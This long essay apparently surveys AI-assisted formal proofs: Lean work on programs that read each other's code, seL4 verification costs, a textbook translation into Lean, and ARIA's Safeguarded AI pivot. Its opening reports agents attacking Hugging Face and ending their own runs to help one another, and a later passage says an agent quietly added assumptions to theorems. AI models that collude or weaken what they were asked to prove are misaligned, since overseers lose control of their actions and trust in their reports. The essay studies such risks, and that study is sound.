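A few groups have already used Lean on agent foundations. In the largest of these projects, which relied heavily on commercial AI, Duclaux and colleagues formalised open-source game theory, the study of programs that read each other's code before they act. This field was unusually ready for an AI prover because most of its basic definitions were over a decade old and a 2022 paper by Andrew Critch and colleagues included a numbered list of open problems.

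Collusion between AI systems, the practical reason for studying such programs, has also become less hypothetical. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports that, during the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, although this looked irrational for each agent individually.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Duclaux and colleagues use, a player gets these payoffs:

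| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting always scores one point more than cooperating, so two rational players get 0 each instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. But if each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing, switching to a program that defects may change what the other program does. The switch therefore no longer guarantees a higher score.

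The simplest program that exploits this is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, neither gains by switching to another program. But *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that CliqueBot defects against any program with different code, even one that behaves identically. The paper's FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. DupocBot is essentially FairBot with proofs limited to k symbols, so its search always ends.

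No opponent can exploit DupocBot by defecting while DupocBot cooperates, because the proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, from 1955, lets two copies of DupocBot cooperate. The theorem is that if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic proves □P → P, where □P means "P has a proof in the system", then it also proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can already prove. This is surprising because a sound system's proofs always have true conclusions, so □P → P is true for every P. When P is "0 = 1", for example, □P → P amounts to the claim that the system contains no contradiction, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that about itself.

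Barasz and colleagues apply it to two FairBots, which needn't have the same code. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates".

1. If A has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, so the system proves □A → B. In the same way, it proves □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So the system proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

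Mutual defection had seemed just as consistent. The programs avoid it because they act on proofs of cooperation.

These FairBots search through proofs of any length, which real programs can't do. Barasz and colleagues chose the unlimited version partly because proofs about real programs that call each other are "difficult and untidy". Critch had published a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in 2019. By this theorem, if the system can prove, for every large enough k, that a proof of P(k) within k symbols would make P(k) true, then such a proof exists for every k above some threshold. The argument doesn't give the threshold, so we know that two DupocBots cooperate when k is large enough, but not how large it must be.

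The theorem also exposes an error in the 2022 paper. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. As an example, they said it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. But "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is automatically true whenever DIMCID defects, so a proof that DIMCID defects would give it the proof it needs to defect. This is □P → P again, where P is "DIMCID defects". Duclaux and colleagues conclude that, for large k, DIMCID defects against everybody.

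### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") cooperates by default, unlike DupocBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and defects only if it finds one. Critch and colleagues listed the result of DupocBot against CupodBot as an open problem. The argument for two FairBots doesn't apply here, because DupocBot looks for a proof of cooperation and CupodBot looks for a proof of defection.

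Soundness rules out only one result, DupocBot cooperating while CupodBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues deal with the others by swapping the two actions:

1. Take any proof in the system and replace "cooperate" with "defect" and "defect" with "cooperate" throughout. The result is another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms treat the two symbols alike.
2. Make the same swap in DupocBot's code and it becomes CupodBot. Swap CupodBot's code and it becomes DupocBot.
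3. If a program finds the proof it wants, its swapped version finds the swapped proof within the same limit. So if we swap both programs in a match, both of their actions swap as well.
4. Swapping both programs in DupocBot against CupodBot gives CupodBot against DupocBot, which is the same match with the players in the other order. Each program must therefore play the opposite of what the other plays.
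5. Either DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects, or the reverse. Since nobody can exploit DupocBot, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k. DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. DupocBot fails to prove that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot fails to prove that DupocBot defects, although both statements are true. Two DupocBots cooperate for large k, so the swap implies that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default.

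The second step is harder than it looks. Sentences in the proof system can refer only to numbers, so a sentence about DupocBot has to refer to it by a code number. Swapping the symbols for the two actions wouldn't change that number, so the sentence would still be about DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that contains the action symbols, built so that swapping them turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. An ordinary written proof could easily omit this detail, but a Lean proof has to include it.

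### Who did what

Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure of the formalization. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the Lean, in the usual cycle of attempt and correction. The whole thing has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. It took about two months, with changes recorded on 23 days:

| Part of the work | Days with recorded changes | Lines |
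|---|---|---|
| The proof system, and Löb's theorem resting on one unproved assumption | 4 | 23,000 |
| A proof of that assumption | 5 | 96,000 |
| Results of matches among 12 programs | 8 | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information about each other | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reorganising and checking | 5 | 6,000 |

Three-fifths of the formalization's lines deal with one assumption. The argument for Löb's theorem requires that if a statement has a proof of length ℓ, the system can prove that fact, and that this second proof isn't enormously longer than the first. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the second proof's length grows in proportion to ℓ. The new formalization proves a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16. Under this limit, doubling ℓ could multiply the length by about 65,000, but the argument still works for large enough k because it uses the limit only for proofs that are tiny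 compared with k.

This is the strongest evidence so far that commercial AI can relieve a burden in agent foundations. Barasz and colleagues had put aside this sort of bookkeeping about proof lengths in 2014. It was tedious, but the result could be stated exactly, so the agents could keep going until Lean accepted the proof. It's hard to imagine six authors writing 96,000 lines by hand to remove one assumption from a paper. But few people were waiting for the result. Logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for limited proofs, so the work made an accepted argument more secure without changing what anyone thought the programs would do.

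The swap argument is better described as human work that AI helped to check. According to the paper's statement on AI use, the team used AI to check mathematical arguments, give feedback on methods, search the literature, write code and help with the text, but not to propose or refine hypotheses, interpret the experiments or set the direction of the research. The swap argument takes about two pages, so a logician could check it without a computer.

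Duclaux and colleagues don't report how often the agents failed or what they cost, so we can't calculate a success rate or a price per solution like those from the tests on Erdős problems. The line count isn't a good substitute, because AI-written proofs can be much longer than necessary. Nobody has to read all the proofs, because the kernel checks them, and the code contains no `sorry` and adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. A sceptical reader can inspect the ten definitions on which the results rest.

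The authors work at ETH Zürich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Oxford, Toronto and an organisation called EuroSafeAI. None lists an affiliation with any of the three agent foundations groups that McAleese counted. Most of the gains in the Kinect and mouse studies came from newcomers, and this project at least fits that pattern. But there's no sign that AI tools drew the team to the subject. They say they chose it because they are interested in collusion between AI systems.

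### An answer for one proof system

The first step of the swap argument depends on how Duclaux and colleagues set up their proof system. They use an axiom that one action is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. They also include the swapped form of this axiom, so that swapping a proof never adds a line. If they had made the obvious choice of letting 0 stand for "cooperate" and 1 for "defect", swapping the symbols would have turned a true axiom into a false one, and the argument would have failed.

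This is less suspicious than it may look. Critch and colleagues had only set some conditions on the proof system's efficiency, so anyone who wanted a definite answer had to choose a system. It is also natural to want an answer that doesn't depend on how the actions are numbered.

But another reasonable system could give a different answer. If swapping a proof made it even slightly longer, DupocBot might find its proof just inside the limit while CupodBot's swapped proof fell just outside, and the two programs would no longer have to play opposite actions. So Duclaux and colleagues claim to settle the problem only for their own system. They haven't proved a stronger theorem covering every system that meets Critch's conditions.

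### Results that depend on an unsolved problem

Some matches remain undecided even in the chosen system. The difficulty arises when a program has to prove that another program's search will fail.

When a search for a proof of up to k symbols fails, the failure may have no proof that short. Duclaux and colleagues show this with AntiBot, a program that searches for a proof that it will defect against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, which can't happen in a sound system, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true but has no proof within the limit.

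DupocBot has the same difficulty against CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. CupodTrollBot will certainly cooperate with DupocBot, but only because its proof search fails. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove that failure within k symbols. Otherwise, it defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates.

Nobody knows whether the proof can be short enough. A short enough proof would settle the open question of how many symbols a system needs to prove that it contains no contradiction of length n or less. Logicians have shown that it needs at least some small power of n, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough.

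This leaves nine of the 78 pairings among the 12 programs undecided. For these, Lean has checked a conditional theorem that gives one result if the proof fits and another if it doesn't. Duclaux and colleagues report the second result by default and then repeat their analysis with the first.

The question also affects PrudentBot, the program that Barasz and colleagues preferred to FairBot. PrudentBot defects against programs that cooperate with everyone, but cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Before cooperating, it checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. When the opponent also searches for proofs, this means proving that the opponent's search would fail, and PrudentBot uses a stronger formal system for that. In the new version with a limit of k symbols for both searches, PrudentBot has no stronger system, so whether it cooperates with a copy of itself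 or with DupocBot depends on the unsolved problem. This shows that the details Barasz and colleagues left out can matter, but it doesn't refute them, because they had expected limited versions of all their theorems to hold "with the right parameters", which might include a larger limit for the second search.

The results relevant to alignment also depend partly on these pairings. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones spread. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. When the team assumed instead that the undecided proofs do fit, 959 of the 1,000 did, so that finding hardly changes.

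They then gave each program a signal with only partial information about its opponent. Programs that needed 80 percent confidence before cooperating reached full cooperation once the signal removed 48 percent of their uncertainty about the opponent's identity. Below that level, they usually all defected. So limiting what AI systems can learn about one another might make collusion less likely. But when the researchers assumed that the undecided proofs fit, the more cautious programs no longer had a single threshold and could also cooperate over separate ranges of low transparency.

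Lean checked the results of the matches used in these simulations. That check does not show whether eight very simple programs resemble language models, and the paper acknowledges that much work remains before the theory applies to language models.

### A test with some failures, and a program from 2014

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a success rate for AI agents on similar theorems. The paper defines nine programs in Lean and gives human-written proofs of how they play against each other in the 45 possible pairings, including each program against itself. An AI system then produced its own proofs for 40 of the 45.

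This test complements the larger project because it reports the failures and includes human proofs for comparison. The AI system could also start from a strategy described in ordinary language, so it did some of the translation into Lean as well as the proving. But it built on a library people had already written and proved results they had already established. An 89 percent success rate under those conditions may be weak evidence of how it would do on new problems.

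*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* claims the first Lean formalization of proof-based open-source game theory, and Duclaux and colleagues claim the first with resource limits. These claims overlap, since the programs in the earlier paper also have limited proof searches. Who was first matters little for the question of tools, and it's encouraging that there were two attempts in one year.

A third case is A. M. Berns's ModalAgents (2026), part of a free Lean library called *Formalized agent foundations*. It covers FairBot, PrudentBot and similar programs from the 2014 paper, with no limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier work.

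Without that limit, the results are much easier to obtain. Barasz and colleagues showed that an ordinary algorithm can work out how any two programs of this kind will play, and two of the researchers implemented such an algorithm in 2014 to check the paper's results. So researchers didn't need modern AI to find out what FairBot and PrudentBot do in the unlimited version. AI helped most where the simple algorithm no longer applied and the only alternative was a very long proof.

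### Claims that go beyond the proofs

Checked proofs can lend authority to claims that nobody has proved. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result about rational choice. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery p gives each outcome x a probability p(x). Suppose that someone's preferences meet four conditions:

- They can compare any two lotteries.
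- If they like p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, then they like p at least as much as r.
- If they rank q between p and r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
- If they prefer p to q, they still prefer it after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

Then there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, and they rank lotteries by the expected value Σ p(x)u(x). Researchers in agent foundations often model agents as maximising expected utility, so a checked version of this theorem is useful.

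Li also claims large benefits for alignment, including "end-to-end formal guarantees from data to aligned behavior". The code printed in the paper doesn't support this. The important claim that a reward model learned from human comparisons will have rational preferences is an axiom in the code, which Lean accepts without proof. The condition that the data cover enough cases requires only one comparison. A function that should construct utilities from preferences gives every outcome a utility of 0, and a comment marks it as a placeholder.

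The safety condition is even weaker. It is meant to make an AI system avoid catastrophic outcomes, and requires that for any lottery with a chance of catastrophe, there is some lottery the system likes at least as much. This is always true because the two lotteries can be the same, so even a system that wanted a catastrophe more than anything else would satisfy the condition.

None of this affects the proof of the original theorem, but it shows why readers need to know which assumptions a Lean proof uses. Ondras handles this better in *Lean-Verified Handshake*. The paper is about games like the Stag Hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly, so defecting may seem safer. Agents make binding commitments through software whose rules ensure that committing to cooperate is never worse than committing to defect.

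That proof assumes a trusted source of information that reports the truth. Ondras states this assumption in Lean and gives an example of a source that fails it, which shows that the assumption rules something out. Each time the code compiles, Lean also checks that the proofs use only its standard axioms. The hardest practical problem, making such a source trustworthy, remains unsolved because the technology that might do it exists only as a design sketch.

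### A free library with one past sponsor

Duclaux and colleagues built on Foundation, a free Lean library that already contained formal arithmetic, a way to code proofs as numbers, and a definition of what counts as a proof, so the Claude agents didn't have to formalise logic from the beginning. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, Foundation is the most advanced library of its kind for mathematical logic.

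Its funding is very different from Anthropic's. In *Formalized Formal Logic*, the project behind the library, Saito and Noguchi ask for donations by email and list one past sponsor, the company Proxima Technology, for 2024–2025. The project's companion library, *ProvabilityLogic*, covers the kind of logic that FairBot and PrudentBot depend on. In the summer of 2026 it had five stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects they like. Anyone can use or adapt it for free, but few people seem to have noticed it.

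Commercial AI did the work of writing proofs, and a library from a project with little funding made that work useful. Logicians had built the library for their own reasons, so open-source game theory was lucky to have it.

Other parts of agent foundations may benefit less. Logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, would make a good next test because its main theorems are already written down. No Lean version has turned up, though one may exist. Natural latents (a theory of the concepts that different minds would share) and infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning when none of an agent's hypotheses is quite right) both use a lot of probability theory. According to Li, Mathlib already has extensive foundations for probability theory, so a missing library might not be the main obstacle there.

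## Case reports: AI in formal verification and ARIA's change of plan

Nobody knows how long the Lean proofs about DupocBot would have taken to write by hand. In formal verification, though, a few teams recorded how much work their proofs took before AI could help, so the recent reports can be compared with those records. The best-known project is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program on the machine can do.

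### What a verified kernel cost

By 2009 the seL4 team had written 8,700 lines of C code and proved that the code met its specification. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) says in *Prediction* that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day's work for every line of code.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2. About nine of those 20 person-years went on tools and libraries that later projects can reuse, so a second kernel would take less work. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years and thinks it could do it again in under 10.

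Much of the effort went into invariants, properties that must hold before and after every operation. For example, every reference the kernel might use must point to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and most depend on one another, so a small change to the code could require a lot of work on the proof. One new feature affected less than 5 percent of the code, but repairing the proof took about one person-year.

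Students and developers using the kernel had found 16 defects in the C code before the team started verifying it in earnest. Verification found another 144, most of them simple slips such as typing errors, though many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

### Translating a textbook

The biggest saving that anyone has claimed since then comes from Theorem, a startup that sells nothing like a kernel yet but wants AI to be as good at verification as it is at writing ordinary code. In February 2026, Theorem's *lf-lean* described how AI models had translated *Logical Foundations*, a textbook, into Lean. The original uses Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. The book contains 1,276 statements, and every translation came with a proof that it was equivalent to the original:

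1. A program reads a Rocq statement and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI agent writes the Lean version.
3. Another program converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language.
4. The agent proves that the two are equivalent.
5. A checker confirms that the proof is valid, proves the right theorem and makes no forbidden assumptions. If it fails, the agent tries again.

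Mathematicians often call two things "equivalent" if each can be converted into the other and back without losing anything. In Lean, any two true statements are equivalent in this sense, so "1 = 1" would count as a translation of "2 = 2", and "true" as a translation of "my compiler is correct". Theorem therefore also required the parts of the two statements to match.

The agents translated 1,237 statements without help. Six very hard statements held up another 33. A person solved the six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. The agents did much better when they could build on translations that had already passed the checker. A model that tried to translate a statement together with everything it depended on never succeeded with more than nine dependencies.

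By Theorem's own estimate, people would have needed about 2.75 person-years for the whole job, which would make AI more than 350 times as fast. Both figures in this comparison are doubtful. The 15 hours cover only the six statements that a person solved and leave out the work of building the system. The post has eleven authors, and if building the system took several people a few months, the first book may have saved little or no labour. Theorem would then save labour only by reusing the system on other code.

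The estimate of human effort is also shaky. Most of it depends on a rate of 2,558 lines per person-year, the median for past projects such as seL4. Theorem describes the 2.5 person-years as the time needed to write 215,000 lines of proof, but the rate counts lines of the program being verified, which are far fewer:

- 6,000 lines of textbook statements ÷ 2,558 ≈ 2.3 person-years
- 215,000 lines of proof ÷ 2,558 ≈ 84 person-years

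So the published figure roughly matches the length of the textbook rather than the length of the proofs. Using the textbook is more sensible, but it still assumes that translating a student exercise takes as long per line as verifying an operating system.

Translation is also unusually convenient because the original program serves as the specification. Theorem hopes to use the same approach for other tasks that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as making it faster or tidying it up. A person would define "correct" once for each kind of task, and a program would then generate the specification for every new case. This could be very useful to companies with a lot of old code. It helps less with an AI system that controls a power grid, because no earlier version exists that everybody agrees is safe.

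A correct translation may also be unpleasant to read. Gross (2026), who led the project, calls the result "non-idiomatic" in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*. Students who want to learn from the book in Lean can use *Software Foundations in Lean*, a separate edition with two volumes complete and a third in draft.

### Benchmarks of verified code

Theorem also argues that AI is getting better at verification faster than expected, and it supports this with a chart. The chart includes three earlier benchmarks, AlphaVerus, FVAPPS and Verina, in which an AI system has to write a program and prove it correct. For each one, Theorem measured how long people took to program the hardest problem that AI had solved. It then drew a trend through these three points and its own result, and compared this with METR's trend for ordinary software tasks. (METR is a research organisation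 that measures what AI agents can do.)

Four points are very few for a trend, especially when the steepest part depends on the company's own project. The two trends also measure different things. METR's main figure is the length of task a model completes half the time, while the other trend tracks the hardest problem solved in a benchmark, which may be one lucky success among many failures.

Tests by other groups had more modest results. Cobblestone has a language model attempt a proof in Rocq, keeps the parts that work and tries again on the rest. It proved up to 58 percent of theorems from open-source projects when it also got hints about the structure of the proof or useful lemmas. A run cost $1.25 and took about 15 minutes on average. On APE-Bench I, which is based on real changes to Mathlib, models handled small edits well but did much worse on complicated ones. Both results date from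 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably score higher. But the second result matters because, as seL4 shows, much of the cost of verified software comes from repairing proofs when the code changes.

### Two research papers and the mistakes in them

The Galois author's 2025 trial of Claude Code covered about half of a paper he had helped write and produced 2,535 lines of Lean. A student describes a similar 2026 attempt with Claude Opus 4.7 in *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a post on the blog of UW PLSE, a University of Washington research group. The student had taken one class on proof assistants and hadn't enjoyed using them.

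The student's paper is about rounding, which computers do constantly because they can store only some numbers exactly. Rounding twice can give the wrong answer. For example, 0.46 rounds to 0.5 to one decimal place, which then rounds up to 1, but 0.46 rounded directly to a whole number is 0. The paper had eight theorems about number formats and when double rounding is safe, each with a pen-and-paper proof.

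The agent proved the first few theorems in less than an hour. Then the student noticed that it had added assumptions to some theorems and asked it to remove them. It tried for a while, gave up, and eventually produced a counterexample. The paper used a method called rounding to odd, whose definition didn't cover some unusual cases. The student fixed the definition and restarted the agent, which found a second counterexample. This time the theorem did need an extra assumption, though a weaker one than the agent had added.

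The agent proved all eight theorems in nearly two workdays, with more than 5,000 lines of Lean. It used over a third of a week's allowance on a subscription someone else paid for. The student found only minor errors in the paper but was "surprisingly exhausted" from watching the agent.

The two trials are more informative about the kind of expertise formalisation needed than about how much Claude had improved. An expert formalised half a paper in the first, and a near-beginner formalised a whole one in the second. Claude had certainly improved, but the papers were different, both authors judged their own results, and neither did the same work by hand for comparison. According to the Galois author, anyone who wanted to formalise a paper in 2024 had to spend years learning how, persuade one of the few experts to help, or give up. By 2026 the Washington student could do it with very little knowledge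 of Lean, but had to know enough about rounding to see that an added assumption was suspicious.

The Galois author's experience mattered too, because Claude sometimes wrote a misunderstanding into code comments and later treated those comments as correct. Only about half of his Lean code was proofs. He says that to be sure of the formalization, he would have to audit the definitions carefully, which would also be arduous.

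### Kleppmann's prediction

Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like the one for seL4, and for most software the bugs have been cheaper than the proofs. Verification makes economic sense when

cost of the specification + cost of the proof < expected cost of the bugs it prevents

AI reduces the work needed to prove code correct. Kleppmann thinks it will also increase the need for proofs, because companies will have more AI-written code than people can review. He would trust such code more than handwritten code if the AI could prove it correct.

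One objection is that many organisations don't know what to specify. The Washington student was writing precise mathematics for publication in a specialist subject, and still left gaps in the definitions. A company that has added features to its billing system for fifteen years would probably do worse. Kleppmann agrees that the difficulty will move to the specification, but says that writing one is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and that AI agents could help. He is probably right about the total effort. But once proofs take little effort, most of the remaining work will be in the specification, and a kernel can't check whether a company has specified the right thing.

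Kleppmann also mentions that users often bear the cost of bugs, rather than the company that wrote the software. This may be a harder problem for his prediction, because the company then has little reason to pay for a proof, even if the proof is worth far more than it costs.

Even good proofs may be hard to combine. In its opinion piece *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, Galois complains that the field has dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C. A proof about a program in one framework can't easily be joined to a proof about the compiler or the operating system in another. Galois thinks AI can help build common foundations much faster than before, but somebody has to decide what they should be and persuade everyone to use them. Galois does this kind of work for a living, so it has a financial interest in the matter.

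### Who pays for verification

Some large companies already use proofs in their products. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, describes two examples:

- Amazon uses SampCert, which has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, in a service that lets companies analyse shared data. SampCert generates the random noise that stops anyone from working out whether a particular person's records are in the data.
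- Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in the language Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, so that people can prove things about the code as its engineers wrote it.

SampCert's proof relies on Fourier analysis from Mathlib, so Amazon itself benefited from the work of mathematicians who were mostly volunteers. Neither case shows that the company wanted AI to write proofs, but a company that wants proofs presumably wants them to be cheaper.

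Investors have also backed startups in the field. Sequent, which sells AI-assisted proofs about smart contracts, raised $2.2 million, according to Disrupts' *Sequent raises $2.2m to prove smart contracts safe by maths*, which an AI assistant drafted from the company's announcement. Sequent's founder was responsible for a bug that attackers exploited in 2023 at Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange that is now Sequent's first customer.

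Processors would be another natural use, since mistakes in a chip are hard to correct once it has been sold, and ARIA lists them as a possible application. No report of a chip maker buying AI-written proofs has turned up, though such work could easily be secret. Lean also still relies on gifts. In July 2025 the project announced another $10 million from Alex Gerko, half for Mathlib and half for the nonprofit that develops Lean.

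Verified software has customers, some of them very rich, but guaranteed-safe AI is a different product. Amazon wants to know that its noise generator has the right distribution, and Microsoft wants to know that its encryption code is correct. Neither needs for that a mathematical model of the world in which an AI system acts, or a proof that the system won't cause harm in it. Better provers will help with both kinds of proof, but customers for verified software won't pay for the models and specifications that guaranteed-safe AI needs.

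ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million of public money for this second kind of work. In 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award because it expected AI companies to produce the same capabilities anyway. The cancellation is the clearest case of a funder acting on the spillover argument.

### ARIA's original plan

ARIA described the idea in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024). David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by davidad, directed the programme. He wanted to use a powerful AI system without letting it act in the world directly. For a power grid, the procedure might go like this:

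1. People and AI write a mathematical model of the grid, including what is uncertain about it.
2. People agree on a specification, for example an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.
3. A powerful AI system, kept in a secure facility, designs a smaller program to control the grid. It also produces a certificate, a proof that the program meets the specification in the model.
4. A simple checker tests the certificate, and only a program that passes leaves the facility.

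ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". According to *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's revised thesis, ARIA originally aimed to show that gatekeepers could make money in industries where mistakes are dangerous, and so help persuade the world that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

The programme had three technical areas. The first would create a language and software for writing models, specifications and certificates. The second would develop the machine learning needed to use them, and the third would apply the results to problems such as balancing electricity grids.

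ARIA made unusual demands of whoever did the machine learning. In June 2025 it invited bids for a single £18 million award, after an earlier call that offered up to five small teams three and a half months' funding to write proposals. The June call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required the winner to be a British nonprofit with world-class cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to make sure its technology served humanity. Companies and universities could not do the work themselves, but they could set up a separate nonprofit for it. Applicants also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders by 1 October.

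ARIA had considered commercial progress. In the call, it asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed and to predict how much general improvements in AI would raise those scores by the end of 2027.

### "By default"

Davidad explained the cancellation in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same pattern. He told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him, because he expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon "by default". One colleague asked why they didn't just stop, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

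His forecast was reasonable, and some later evidence supports it. By autumn 2026, Moalla and colleagues' h1 could solve nearly every problem on a hard theorem-proving benchmark using a general model and simple tools. An expensive team that started training its own prover in January 2026 might well have been overtaken before it finished.

But nobody had tested the forecast on the team's intended job. METR had measured performance on general software tasks, not on building mathematical models of power grids. Under the June 2025 timetable, researchers would not finish defining the programme's new language until September 2026, and the software for it would take another year. No company could have trained a model on a language that didn't exist yet, so ARIA had to assume that general skill in mathematics and programming would transfer.

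ARIA plans to improve the odds by publishing its tools and examples for AI companies to use in training. Davidad says the companies are eager for new, difficult tasks. If this works, companies will pay to train the models, and the public will pay for the material that makes the training relevant. This costs less than an £18 million laboratory, but it depends on companies choosing ARIA's tasks over the many others available.

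### Where the £18 million went

ARIA moved the money to the first technical area, the tools. The revised thesis also changed the numbering, so that "Technical Area 2" now refers to something completely different:

| | Original programme | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Area 1 | Language and software for models, specifications and proofs | The same, with more money and a wider scope |
| Technical Area 2 | Machine learning (cancelled) | Applications, starting with cybersecurity |
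| Technical Area 3 | Applications in energy, transport and other physical systems | None |

Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start and took over from davidad as director, expects AI agents to write far more proofs than people can read. Existing proof assistants store everything as text files that people edit one at a time. The new tools are meant to let many agents work at once on a shared database that accepts a claim only if it comes with a valid proof. Other projects will help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions in them, because mistakes in the specifications can still get through.

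The theoretical work still includes AI systems that act in the physical world. Suppose a neural network controls a machine and should always bring it back to a safe resting state. Proving this from the network's millions of weights may be hopeless. A certificate can avoid the problem by giving every state x a number V(x) such that

- V(x) is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else
- V gets smaller at every step that the machine takes from any other state

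Under suitable mathematical conditions, the machine then has to approach the resting state, however complicated the network is. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. Finding one can be very hard, but a second neural network can learn one from examples, and checking it is much easier. General AI models could be as useful here as they are in Lean, because the checker rejects their bad suggestions.

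These are mostly complements in the sense used earlier. ARIA stopped funding the part that companies were likely to build and moved the money to parts they probably wouldn't. This is a sensible way for an agenda with a limited budget to use a spillover, if the forecast is right.

### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA then dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems but let the existing projects finish. Finding a customer could take a lot of work. One project's team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to find out where verified AI could help supply drugs, and is now working with companies to test the results.

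The new applications are in cybersecurity. Davidad's first idea was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Before AI could help, an American defence project called HACMS had shown that formally verified software could be very secure. Attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems that used seL4, including a helicopter with people on board, but did not breach the verified parts. However, the effort needed for the proofs grew quickly with the size of the system. ARIA wants to find out how much AI can reduce that effort.

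ARIA first invited applications until 1 July 2026. Some teams would build and verify security-critical software, and another would try to break it. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a rolling call in which teams work in eight-week cycles and a central team attacks each finished system. This setup makes failure much easier to notice than in most alignment research. It also brings results sooner, which was one of davidad's reasons for the change. With less time before AI transforms society, he wanted the programme to have an effect earlier.

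### Did the free supply serve the original aim?

The cancelled award was nearly a third of the programme's budget, so cancelling it in expectation of spillover left a lot more money for tools. If the original aim was to make AI-written proofs practical, commercial progress has probably brought it closer.

But ARIA also wanted to change how people deploy powerful AI, and the same progress made that harder. The plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous systems closed and use them only through something like a gatekeeper. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the speed of AI progress has proved this assumption wrong. Ammann separately writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient by protecting important systems in a world where powerful AI is widely available.

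The pace of AI progress can't fully explain ARIA's change of plan. Agreement on gatekeepers might have failed even if AI had developed slowly, because governments and companies would have had to accept a burdensome restriction. Still, ARIA cites the pace of progress as a reason both for cancelling the machine-learning award and for giving up on the physical applications. The free tools arrived at the same time as the conditions that made their original use less promising.

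The new aim is worthwhile, and proofs about software could reduce the harm that a badly behaved AI system can do. A verified firewall would protect a water system whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent. But verifying the firewall would not show whether the AI that wrote it was safe to use for other work. Ammann lists a related open question, which is how much the programme can get out of AI agents. That depends partly on whether they stay reliable as they become more capable. Her approach assumes only that people needn't trust them blindly.

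Cybersecurity also has more customers than power-grid models. ARIA is supposed to fund work that wouldn't happen otherwise, and parts of this market might have developed without its funding. Public money seems easier to justify for open tools, and for infrastructure whose owners wouldn't bear all the harm from an attack.

The programme has moved away from agent foundations too. In 2026 ARIA transferred it from a group of projects called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". One of the programme's theory grants went to Vanessa Kosoy for the learning-theoretic agenda, the mathematical theory of intelligent agents. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists that grant and several other theory grants as closed. They may have ended on schedule, but a verified firewall is unlikely to need a theory of agency.

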